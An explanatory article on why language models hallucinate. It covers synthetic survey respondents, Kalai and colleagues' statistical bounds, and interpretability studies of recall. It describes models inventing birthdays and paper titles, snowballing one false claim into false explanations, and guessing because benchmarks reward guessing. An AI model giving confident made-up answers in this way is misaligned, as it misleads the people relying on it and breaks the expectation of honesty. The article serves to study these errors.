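# Hallucination in language models and the use of their outputs as research data

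## What do "hallucination" and "synthetic respondent" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is correct, but they also state falsehoods in the same assured tone as facts, which researchers call hallucination. In the early 2020s social scientists, and then companies, began using these models to create synthetic respondents, which are simulated survey participants. To do this, they describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question and record the output as that person's answer.

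### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

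*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after the words "Can you come". If the last word were "eat" instead, "bananas" would be more likely than "home". The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. It stops at a set length or when the model produces a token that marks the end. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs.

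A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program divides every score *z* by the temperature *T* before it computes the probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

Suppose a model answering a survey question has three candidate tokens, "agree", "disagree" and "unsure", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "agree" rises to 87% and "unsure" falls below 2%. At 2, "agree" falls to 51%. Close to zero, the program picks "agree" every time. A low temperature can therefore make a thousand simulated answers look nearly unanimous. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, lists temperature among four choices that researchers make when simulating survey data, along with the model, the amount of demographic detail and the way of presenting the answer scale.

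The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that are set by training in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language. The resulting program continues documents, and it may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn this program into an assistant by adjusting the parameters further with sample conversations, human ratings of answers and automatic rewards, such as a reward for solving a mathematics problem correctly.

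### Which errors count as hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives without signalling doubt. This definition follows Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters are public, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

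The definition excludes gibberish, which nobody would take for a fact, and "I don't know", which is an abstention. It also excludes a hedged error such as "possibly in June, but I am not sure", which is wrong about Kalai but gives the reader a reason to check.

Researchers who built systems for summarizing or translating documents once used "hallucination" more narrowly, for output that had no basis in the source text. The term later widened to cover unfactual content in general, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces through the literature. Many surveys now keep both senses and give each a name. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations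 in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a model's summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019.

The summary is also false, but a summary can have one of these faults without the other. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, and an unfaithful one may happen to be true. A checker can detect unfaithfulness using only the document, but needs outside evidence to detect a false statement about the world. Researchers define these faults differently, which makes published hallucination rates hard to compare.

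Lying is usually understood as saying something the speaker believes is false, with the intent to mislead. The definition of hallucination concerns only the statement, the facts and the absence of a warning, so it can be applied without settling whether a language model believes anything.

Some researchers dislike the term "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a model that invents a date has perceived nothing. Kalai and colleagues also note that the fault "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". The usual alternative is "confabulation", which neurologists use for patients with damaged memories who fill the gaps with invented events and believe them to be real. That term is closer, but it still compares the model's error to a human illness. "Fabrication" avoids the medical comparison but suggests intent. "Hallucination"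 remains in common use, and the version of the Kalai paper that *Nature* published in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, keeps it.

### The origin of silicon sampling

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with given traits, such as age, sex, education and political party. A model that answers a survey question under such a prompt is a synthetic respondent. Building a whole survey sample this way is called silicon sampling. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in Nate Silver's election newsletter, describes the method using the profile of a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year. The researcher gives a chatbot the profile, asks the survey question, and repeats this a few thousand times with other profiles.

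Argyle and colleagues, six political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, introduced the name and the method in a paper that *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, where most critics had seen a single bias in a model, and that a description of a person would bring out the biases common among people of that kind. They wrote the descriptions in the first person and called them backstories. One reads, in part: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male."

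Silicon sampling was meant to fix a particular distortion. The people who write on the internet do not mirror the electorate, so a model's unprompted output does not either. In symbols, the share of the population that votes a certain way is

*P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)*

where *B* stands for a type of background and the sum runs over all types. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people favour a candidate, and that the young wrote 80% of the text. The text then implies support of 44%. In a population split evenly by age the true figure is 50%. Argyle and colleagues replaced the model's *P(B)* with the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The correction does nothing for the other term, *P(V | B)*, which still comes from the model. If the model has older voters wrong, a perfectly balanced set of backstories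 will reproduce the error faithfully.

The value of synthetic respondents as research data depends on what Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, which is how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the generated responses from human ones. They should be able to infer the persona's traits from the responses. The responses should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The generated data should show the same patterns of association between traits, opinions and behaviour as human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of the four.

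Three studies tested GPT-3. In the first, the model listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, as participants in an earlier survey had done. The team paid 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing their source. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. They guessed the supposed writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 60.1% of the human lists. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

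The second study concerned votes for president. The team gave GPT-3 a backstory followed by the words "I voted for" and recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate's name, without sampling any answers.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES participants | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

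GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the result in the last row. That row has the best match on individual votes and the worst on the overall share. The backstories included party and ideology, which makes the match on individual votes less surprising. GPT-3 picked the right candidate for strong partisans 97% of the time in all three years, but in 2020 it did so only 53% of the time for independents who leaned to neither party, little better than chance.

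In the third study, the model predicted a participant's answer to one ANES question from their answers to eleven others. Associations between pairs of answers were about as strong in the generated data as in the human data.

Argyle and colleagues did not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual. They recommended silicon samples mainly for trying out ideas and question wordings before paying for a real survey; generating the data for their first study had cost $29. But they also wrote that such models could serve "prior to or in the absence of human data", and much of the later industry depends on the second use. They tested a version of GPT-3 that had only been pretrained. Today's silicon samples mostly come from post-trained assistants, and any fidelity GPT-3 showed may not carry over to them.

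### Digital twins

Unlike a persona prompt, which describes a type of person, a digital twin is based on one real person. Its builder gives the model that person's earlier answers, or a long interview, and has it predict the same person's answers to new questions. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), places the options on a scale from the flimsiest, a persona that a chatbot makes up on request, to the closest to life, the digital twin. Synthetic populations, which reproduce the statistical make-up of a group without copying any member, lie between them.

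Companies use the term "digital twin" more loosely. The polling firm Verasight tested what it called digital twins in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). The researchers took 1,000 anonymous profiles from census data and estimated each one's party, ideology and past vote from about 15,000 interviews with other people. A model then output the probability that each profile would choose each answer. No profile was based on a real person's own opinions, so these were synthetic respondents with unusually detailed personas.

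### Who uses synthetic respondents in 2026

Pollsters are mostly experimenting with twins. Gallup announced in spring 2026 that it was testing them with Simile, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers. The model draws on ordinary survey answers and on in-depth interviews, which about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given since autumn 2025. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report early results close enough to human answers to justify further work, but they rule out using simulated responses for Gallup's published population estimates. YouGov offers twins of its panel members and has real members check the simulated output. Ipsos is building twin panels with a Stanford laboratory.

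Market research has gone further. In July 2026 Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of the company's "agentic twins" in autumn 2025 to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile advertises accuracy of 85% to 99%, which is the company's own figure. Its competitor Aaru, valued at $1 billion, counts the accounting firm EY and McDonald's among its clients, and gives its personas the news that such people would be likely to follow. Colgate-Palmolive worked on a method that lets the model reply in free text, then converts the reply into a rating by measuring how close its wording is to reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the method's developers compared it with 9,300 human responses about personal-care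 products.

American campaigns began using the technique before the 2026 midterm elections, Republicans more readily than Democrats. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists who used Aaru to poll simulated voters about candidates and test advertisements on them. Democratic use is harder to judge. One Democratic pollster told Silver's newsletter that any campaign using the method was keeping it "incredibly quiet".

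In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) counts hundreds of academic papers on the subject and is baffled by the enthusiasm. One modest application is pretesting questionnaires. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, compares it with the price of a conventional survey, about $20,000 for four weeks.

Simulated answers have also reached the public as ordinary poll results. In March 2026 Axios reported that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) revealed that the respondents were Aaru's software agents. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, excludes any survey with generated respondents.

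### A birthday and an opinion

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, it returned "15-06". A researcher might tell a model that it is a 45-year-old voter, ask whether the government should spend more on public transport, and get the answer "somewhat agree". Both outputs are short, plausible and unhedged, and the same process of scoring and drawing tokens produced them.

A birth certificate records Kalai's date of birth, so anyone who can see it can check the model's answer. No document can be used to check "somewhat agree", because the prompt fits millions of people without identifying any one of them. Some would agree, some would not, and quite a few have never thought about public transport. A pollster could ask a thousand voters aged 45 and measure the response distribution, the share of people who choose each answer. If 30% somewhat agreed, that would be a finding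 about 45-year-old voters, but it couldn't show whether the model's answer was correct for a voter who never existed.

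## Why does training on text produce confident falsehoods?

Language models repeat some falsehoods from their training text, but a model trained only on true statements would still make up details such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argued this mathematically in a preprint and revised the argument for *Nature*. Pretraining aims to match the frequencies of the training text. A model that does this well must give some probability to statements that look just like true ones, and many of those are false.

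### Models that never err

Some language models never state a falsehood, such as one that answers every question with "I don't know" or one that copies out random documents from an error-free training set. A perfect predictor, which gave every text its exact frequency in the language, would not err either, but it would need a prohibitively large training set. A theorem therefore cannot state that all language models hallucinate, and must instead relate a model's errors to how well the model matches the language it was trained on. The abstaining and copying models both match it badly.

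### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues connect text generation to binary classification, or sorting things into two classes, by asking whether each output is valid. This lets them apply decades of statistical research on classification errors to generated text.

Let *X* be the set of all plausible texts, for example every statement that gives some person a birthday. *X* splits into the valid texts *V*, which include abstentions, and the errors *E*. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in these two sets. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which is assumed to contain no errors, and the trained model's output follows a distribution *p̂*. The error rate *err* is the share of the model's output that falls in *E*.

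Now imagine an exam. Half of its statements come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are an even random sample of *E*. The model's own probabilities serve as its exam answers. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as "error" otherwise. The share of exam statements that this rule puts in the wrong class is *errᵢᵢᵥ*, where the letters stand for "is it valid". The theorem is

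*err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ*

The last symbol, *δ*, measures miscalibration. If *T* is the set of all texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|, then *δ* is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output in *T* and the share of the training distribution in *T*, or |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to fail the exam. One is to label a false statement "valid". Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam, but the model produces a mislabeled one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share.

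The other mistake is to label a valid statement "error". Suppose valid statements below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the exam. About 30% of a calibrated model's output, give or take *δ*, must then also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for little of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the exam figure.

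One person's birthday illustrates the bound. The training text never mentions the person, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date "error". It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the exam, so *errᵢᵢᵥ* is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. Leaving abstentions aside, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

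If the model instead put all its probability on one wrong date, *δ* would be 1 and the bound would fall to zero, even though the model would be wrong every time. The theorem gives a minimum error rate for calibrated models but does not imply that uncalibrated models make fewer errors.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, which is high when the model gives that text low probability. Suppose that 50% of a model's output lies above the threshold, but only 40% of the training distribution does. Scaling down the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor has a magnitude of exactly *δ*, the gap between the two shares. As long as *δ* is not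 zero, this simple adjustment can still improve the model, so a well-trained model should have a small *δ*.

The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make that adjustment. Evidence from GPT-4 supports it. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

A small *δ* does not require much knowledge. A model that gives every text the same probability has a *δ* of zero. Likewise, a forecaster can pass a similar test by announcing a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

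### Facts that appear once

The minimum depends on *errᵢᵢᵥ*, which is low for spelling because words follow patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. Kalai and colleagues describe such facts with a simplified model in which every question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. If the training text never answers a question, we can treat its correct answer as if it were picked after training. No rule for labelling candidate answers to such a question can then beat a coin toss on average, so *errᵢᵢᵥ* is at least about half the share of questions with unseen answers. The theorem doubles *errᵢᵢᵥ*, so the minimum is at least about the whole share.

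We can estimate that share from the data, even though it concerns facts the data don't contain. Alan Turing found the method, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook. The Good-Turing estimate is a 12% chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook. This is because, if we set aside each sighting in turn and compare it with the other 99, exactly 12 of the 100 belong to a species not found among the others.

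A fact that appears exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions, is a singleton. The singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

*err ≥ s − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

Here min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses to each question (the correct answer and "I don't know"). The term with *N* allows for an unlucky sample, and ln is the natural logarithm.

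For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the second term is 2/364, or 0.005, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least 0.18 − *δ*, so a well-calibrated model would give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. With 1 million examples, the bound drops to about 0.08 − *δ*. With 10,000, the third term, which corrects for bad luck, exceeds 0.20, so the bound is useless.

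The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*, where the result is Theorem 3 instead of Theorem 2. The supplement to the *Nature* article derives them from the term 6 ln(3*N*/*γ*), where *γ* is the accepted chance of failure. When *γ* is 1%, this equals 6 ln *N* + 6 ln 300, and Kalai and colleagues round 6 ln 300, about 34.2, up to 35. They also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the minimum error rate. It memorizes every answer in the training data, guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions, and abstains as often as the training distribution does. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 0.201.

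The 20% is a share of training examples, which can differ greatly from the share of people. If 100 birthday mentions cover two celebrities 40 times each and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 22 people appear only once. The error rate also gives more weight to questions that come up often. The memorizing model recalls every singleton and errs only about people who are absent from the data, so the singletons are not necessarily the facts that a model gets wrong. Real models also fail to retain some facts that appear only once, which adds errors.

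The earlier version of this result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and abstentions. The later version, which includes them, shows that adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text, and still guesses in the remaining cases.

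Singletons explain some hallucinations better than others. Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article titles also recur, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other people's references, but invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

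### Experiments with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons and calibration affect hallucination. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by repeating some records much more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate here because the models' calibration also worsened. Some of these errors also occur because a bigram model picks the year from the genre alone, so after "drama" it may give the year of any drama in the data.

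They then trained four small transformers, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less. Next, using data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they deliberately worsened the smallest model's calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucinations remained common.

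Late repetition instead increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, which share the left-to-right design of today's chatbots. Only repetition early in training reduced them, by 8% to 10%, so the method is doubtful as a practical remedy.

The results give the theory encouraging but limited support. Miao and Kearns looked for the predicted direction of each effect and did not strictly check the inequality. The strength of the relationships varied a lot between models and data sets. The models were tiny by current standards and learned only one narrow kind of fact. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who therefore appear to have reviewed this test of their own theory.

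### Other causes of error

Counting letters requires no rare knowledge, but models have often failed at it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. One difficulty is that the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor model, meaning one that represents a learnable rule badly.

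The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it, had a simpler version of the same problem. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model has to make the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model is wrong half the time. Training on more text would not help unless the model also used more of the preceding words.

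Some falsehoods are simply copied from the training text. The theorem assumes that this text has no errors, and the many errors in real text can only add to the problem. Cleaning the data reduces copied errors, but it cannot supply a birthday that nobody wrote down. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) do not count copied errors as hallucinations, but a reader cannot tell the two apart in a chatbot's answer.

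Models also err on questions unlike those in their training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare enough to mislead some models. *Embers of autoregression* predicts more broadly that the frequency of a piece of text influences a model even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant, such as reversing a list, and reports extensive evidence for this.

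Most of these causes would affect any model fitted to text. The birthday argument doesn't depend on transformers, or even on predicting one word at a time, and any statistical model can copy errors or meet unfamiliar questions. Poor representation does depend on the model's design, but the trigram model in the example predates transformers by decades. Transformers can also learn to count letters, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. A cause more specific to transformers may be "diluted attention", in which attention spreads so thinly over a long text that no single token has much influence. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists it among the causes that earlier researchers proposed.

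### Is hallucination inevitable?

Hallucination is inevitable in a trivial sense, because most language models give every possible text some probability, however small, and so will eventually produce a false one. Xu and colleagues make the much stronger argument that no computable model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts.

Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. They list all the models in some class, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question differs from the outputs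 of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The argument's weakness is its step from this constructed truth to the real world. The theorem shows that every model fails to match some possible set of correct answers. A pocket calculator would fail in a world where 3 + 8 is 12, but that is no reason to distrust calculators. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one. Their best support is problems that are hard to compute. For example, listing all strings of *n* letters takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, so a model with limited time must fail when *n* is large enough.

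In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues argue that even infinitely many errors may hardly matter in practice if they fall on questions that people almost never ask. They deny in their subtitle that the innate inevitability of hallucinations can explain practical problems with language models. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their own proof: it does not cover models that get outside information from databases or search engines, and a model that never answers does not hallucinate.

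Other researchers have studied what a model must give up to avoid errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a program that sees only valid examples of an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For any countable list of candidate languages, they found a method that eventually stops making mistakes, but it covers less and less of the language as it becomes more reliable.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this loss is usually unavoidable. Suppose the valid items are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest value upwards, and the lowest of a thousand examples is −41. A program that prints only numbers above −41 is always right. A program meant to cover every valid number must either include or exclude −42, and no quantity of valid examples can show whether there is a lowest value. The same conflict between validity and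 breadth arises for most interesting collections of languages and for every program that generates text token by token, including one connected to a code interpreter. It disappears if the training data also contain examples marked as invalid. In the number case, a single invalid number would show that there is a lowest value. Human ratings of answers in post-training provide such examples, but only for a small part of what a model might write.

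Kalai and colleagues argue more simply that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it cannot be calibrated in the sense of the theorem. In the birthday example, an error rate of zero requires a *δ* of at least 0.18, because the abstaining model produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, and this difference increases *δ*.

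Calibration here means agreement with the frequencies of the text. A model that abstains can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining alone will not produce such a model, because it pushes *δ* towards zero. Post-training can produce one, although most benchmarks reward guessing.

Silicon sampling, which uses a language model to simulate survey respondents, requires the model's answers to match the frequencies in the population. If 30% of 45-year-old voters somewhat agree with a proposal, about 30% of the synthetic answers for that group should be "somewhat agree". A model that abstained whenever it lacked the facts about a particular voter would lose this match and return a survey full of "I don't know".

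## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing?

Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not describe how a model computes any particular false answer. Other researchers have studied this by recording the numbers inside a model as it answers, changing some of them and observing how the output changes. In several models, they found internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, the model may invent an answer.

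### How a model recalls a fact

A model that has learned who owns Beats Music will continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this kind of recall in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences for each. Besides attention, every transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's list of numbers separately.

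In the first step, feed-forward networks in the early layers add information associated with the subject, "Beats Music", to the numbers for its last token. The team observed this by converting the numbers into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward networks reduced the share of top tokens related to the subject by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

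Next, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the next word. Attention in the middle and upper layers then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's numbers. Before this step, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens those numbers favoured. Afterwards it ranked first, and the final layers made it the most probable next token. Blocking the path from the subject to the last token in these layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

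The extraction step was visible in 68% of GPT-2's answers, and newer models do not all work the same way. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward networks are important in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that could recall a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. Recall usually required several layers, often with unneeded ones in between, and most facts could also be recalled through other layers.

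These experiments used facts that the models got right. When a model has not learned the attribute, it has nothing correct to extract, but it still produces a next token. The relation alone makes some tokens more likely than others. For example, the name of a sport is a good guess after "plays the sport of", whoever the sentence is about.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when given the words as plain text. Asked the same question in a chat format, the model apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated what prevents the guess in the chat format.

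A single neuron in a language model usually has many unrelated functions, so the Anthropic team trained a substitute network with 30 million units called features. A feature often responds to one recognizable concept. The team used the substitute to map how features influence each other, then tested the map by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that push the model towards an apology. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines questions by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

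| Question | Usual reply | Change to "known answer" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Weakened | Eventually a refusal |

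Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and the model credited him with a famous paper from his own field. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did. This activation was apparently enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers. Batson, who co-wrote the study, is less famous, and his name did not activate those features.

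The same explanation might apply to the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Kalai, who is also a published researcher, but the team studied only Claude. Their account of Claude is also incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the ones where it succeeded.

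Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence for such a mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

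Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

The "unknown" feature also reduced attention from the last token to the subject, so it interferes with the extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to use a distinction the model had already learned.

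### How one error leads to another

Each token a model generates influences the ones after it. If a user asks whether 7,919 is a prime number and the reply starts with "No", the most likely continuation is a pair of smaller factors. These will be wrong, because 7,919 is prime.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation. When the team presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge could not explain most of them. Zhang and colleagues called this effect snowballing.

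In newer models, too, a false claim is more likely after another false claim than after a true one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers from open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model made a false claim after a true one only 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest, so its rate had more room to rise. Despite the paper's title, larger models were more accurate overall. On one test, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest.

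Chakrabarti also measured the model's uncertainty by how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty jumped at the first false claim but fell by half within one token, so the text that followed showed little sign of doubt. When a stronger model helped choose the tokens after an error, later false claims fell by 35% to 74%. This supports the idea that early errors cause later ones, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

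Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first token no longer commits them to a conclusion. This can also help with facts that require no reasoning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and because related facts in the reasoning make the right one easier to retrieve.

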